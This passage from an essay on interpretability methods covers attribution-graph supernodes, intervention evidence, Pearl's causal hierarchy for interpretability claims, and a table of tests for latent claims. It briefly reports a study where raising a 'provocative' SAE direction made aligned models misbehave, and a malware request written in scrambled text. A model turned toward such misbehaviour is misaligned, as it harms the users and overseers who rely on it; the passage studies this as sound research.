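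Ameisen and colleagues handle splitting by manually grouping latents into "supernodes". In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents respond to "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts. They treat the three as one unit because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt and all three promote the same later latents. A prompt that depended on capitalisation might call for a different grouping. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering latents with similar decoder vectors or connections, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. They conclude that an individual latent is often best understood as a partial contributor to a mechanism.

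A group can include a latent that blends concepts if one of those concepts matters for the prompt. For example, the group for Michael Jordan includes a latent that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. Including it is reasonable for explaining one answer about basketball, but the latent would be a poor detector of Michael Jordan in other text.

The team then tests each group by changing all its latents together. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas latents in the prompt about state capitals. This weakened the Texas latents but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they inhibited the Texas latents and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.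 The swap is good evidence that the Texas group supplies the state in this prompt.

The intervention is weaker evidence that the group is necessary, because the researchers usually set latents to a negative multiple of their original values, instead of zero, to get clear effects. In the redundancy example, setting one latent to −1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, although setting it to zero would have left the output at 1. Strong inhibition can therefore make a redundant latent look necessary. Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect, which favours positive results.

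Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. Both use the transcoder's weights and hold attention fixed, so the direct effect of one latent on another is nearly certain to match. Effects that pass through further latents, and changes in the model's answer, are more informative. Over 20 prompts, the graph's predicted influence between two latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing which interventions to run, but the interventions are still needed.

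The graphs can also leave out the important part of a mechanism. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware in scrambled text, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity helps explain the answer. For example, Claude has latents for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them, so the graph for a question about Michael Jordan would leave them out. The researchers found these latents by comparing that question with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

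The original method doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds that explanation to the graphs. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the graphs. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the original graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In almost every prompt, they found several mechanisms working in parallel. For example, latents for Michael Jordan and latents that promote any sport both supported the answer "basketball". Evidence that one pathway contributes to an answer therefore rarely shows that it is the only one.

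### Matching the claim to the test

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy. The lowest level concerns associations, such as whether a latent tends to be active when a model refuses a request. The next concerns interventions, such as whether changing the latent changes how often the model refuses. The highest concerns counterfactuals, such as whether the model would have refused a particular request if the latent had been different. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher level.

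They applied this scheme to 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. For roughly half, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported, though the figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". The pattern fits the cases above, where it is easy to go from "steering with this latent causes the behaviour" to "this latent is the cause of the behaviour". Joshi and colleagues call a successful steering direction a "control handle", which leaves open whether the model normally uses that direction.

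They also treat necessity as a counterfactual claim and consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a single latent in a neural network. A researcher can rerun the same prompt, removing only the latent and leaving everything before it unchanged, which nobody can do with a patient in a medical trial. It is harder to choose what to put in the latent's place and to decide whether other latents may compensate. A claim of necessity should therefore specify the replacement and whether other latents may compensate.

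By these standards, OpenAI's study shows that the "provocative" direction is influential, and that raising it is enough to produce two misbehaviours in aligned models at the strengths tested. It does not show that the direction is needed for either, that it is selective, or that another SAE would contain it. Because the score uses projections, a high rank doesn't guarantee that the latent was active.

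The table sets out a test for each kind of claim. For a split concept, "the latent" should be read as the whole group.

| Claim | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The latent is active | Read its activation on the prompt, and on prompts with and without the concept | Whether it affects the output |
| It is influential | Use attribution to choose candidates, then ablate or steer each one and measure the chosen output | Which part of a blended latent is responsible |
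| It is necessary | Set it to zero or its average where the behaviour occurs; if nothing changes, ablate it jointly with possible replacements | Whether it is enough by itself |
| It is sufficient | Restore its normal value where the behaviour is absent, or ablate everything outside the group | Whether other latents could do the same |
| It is selective | Choose other concepts beforehand and measure them during the same intervention | Effects on concepts that nobody measured |
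| It is the same across SAEs | Retrain with other seeds and sizes, find the matching latent or group, and repeat the intervention | Whether it stands for one concept, since SAEs can share the same bias |
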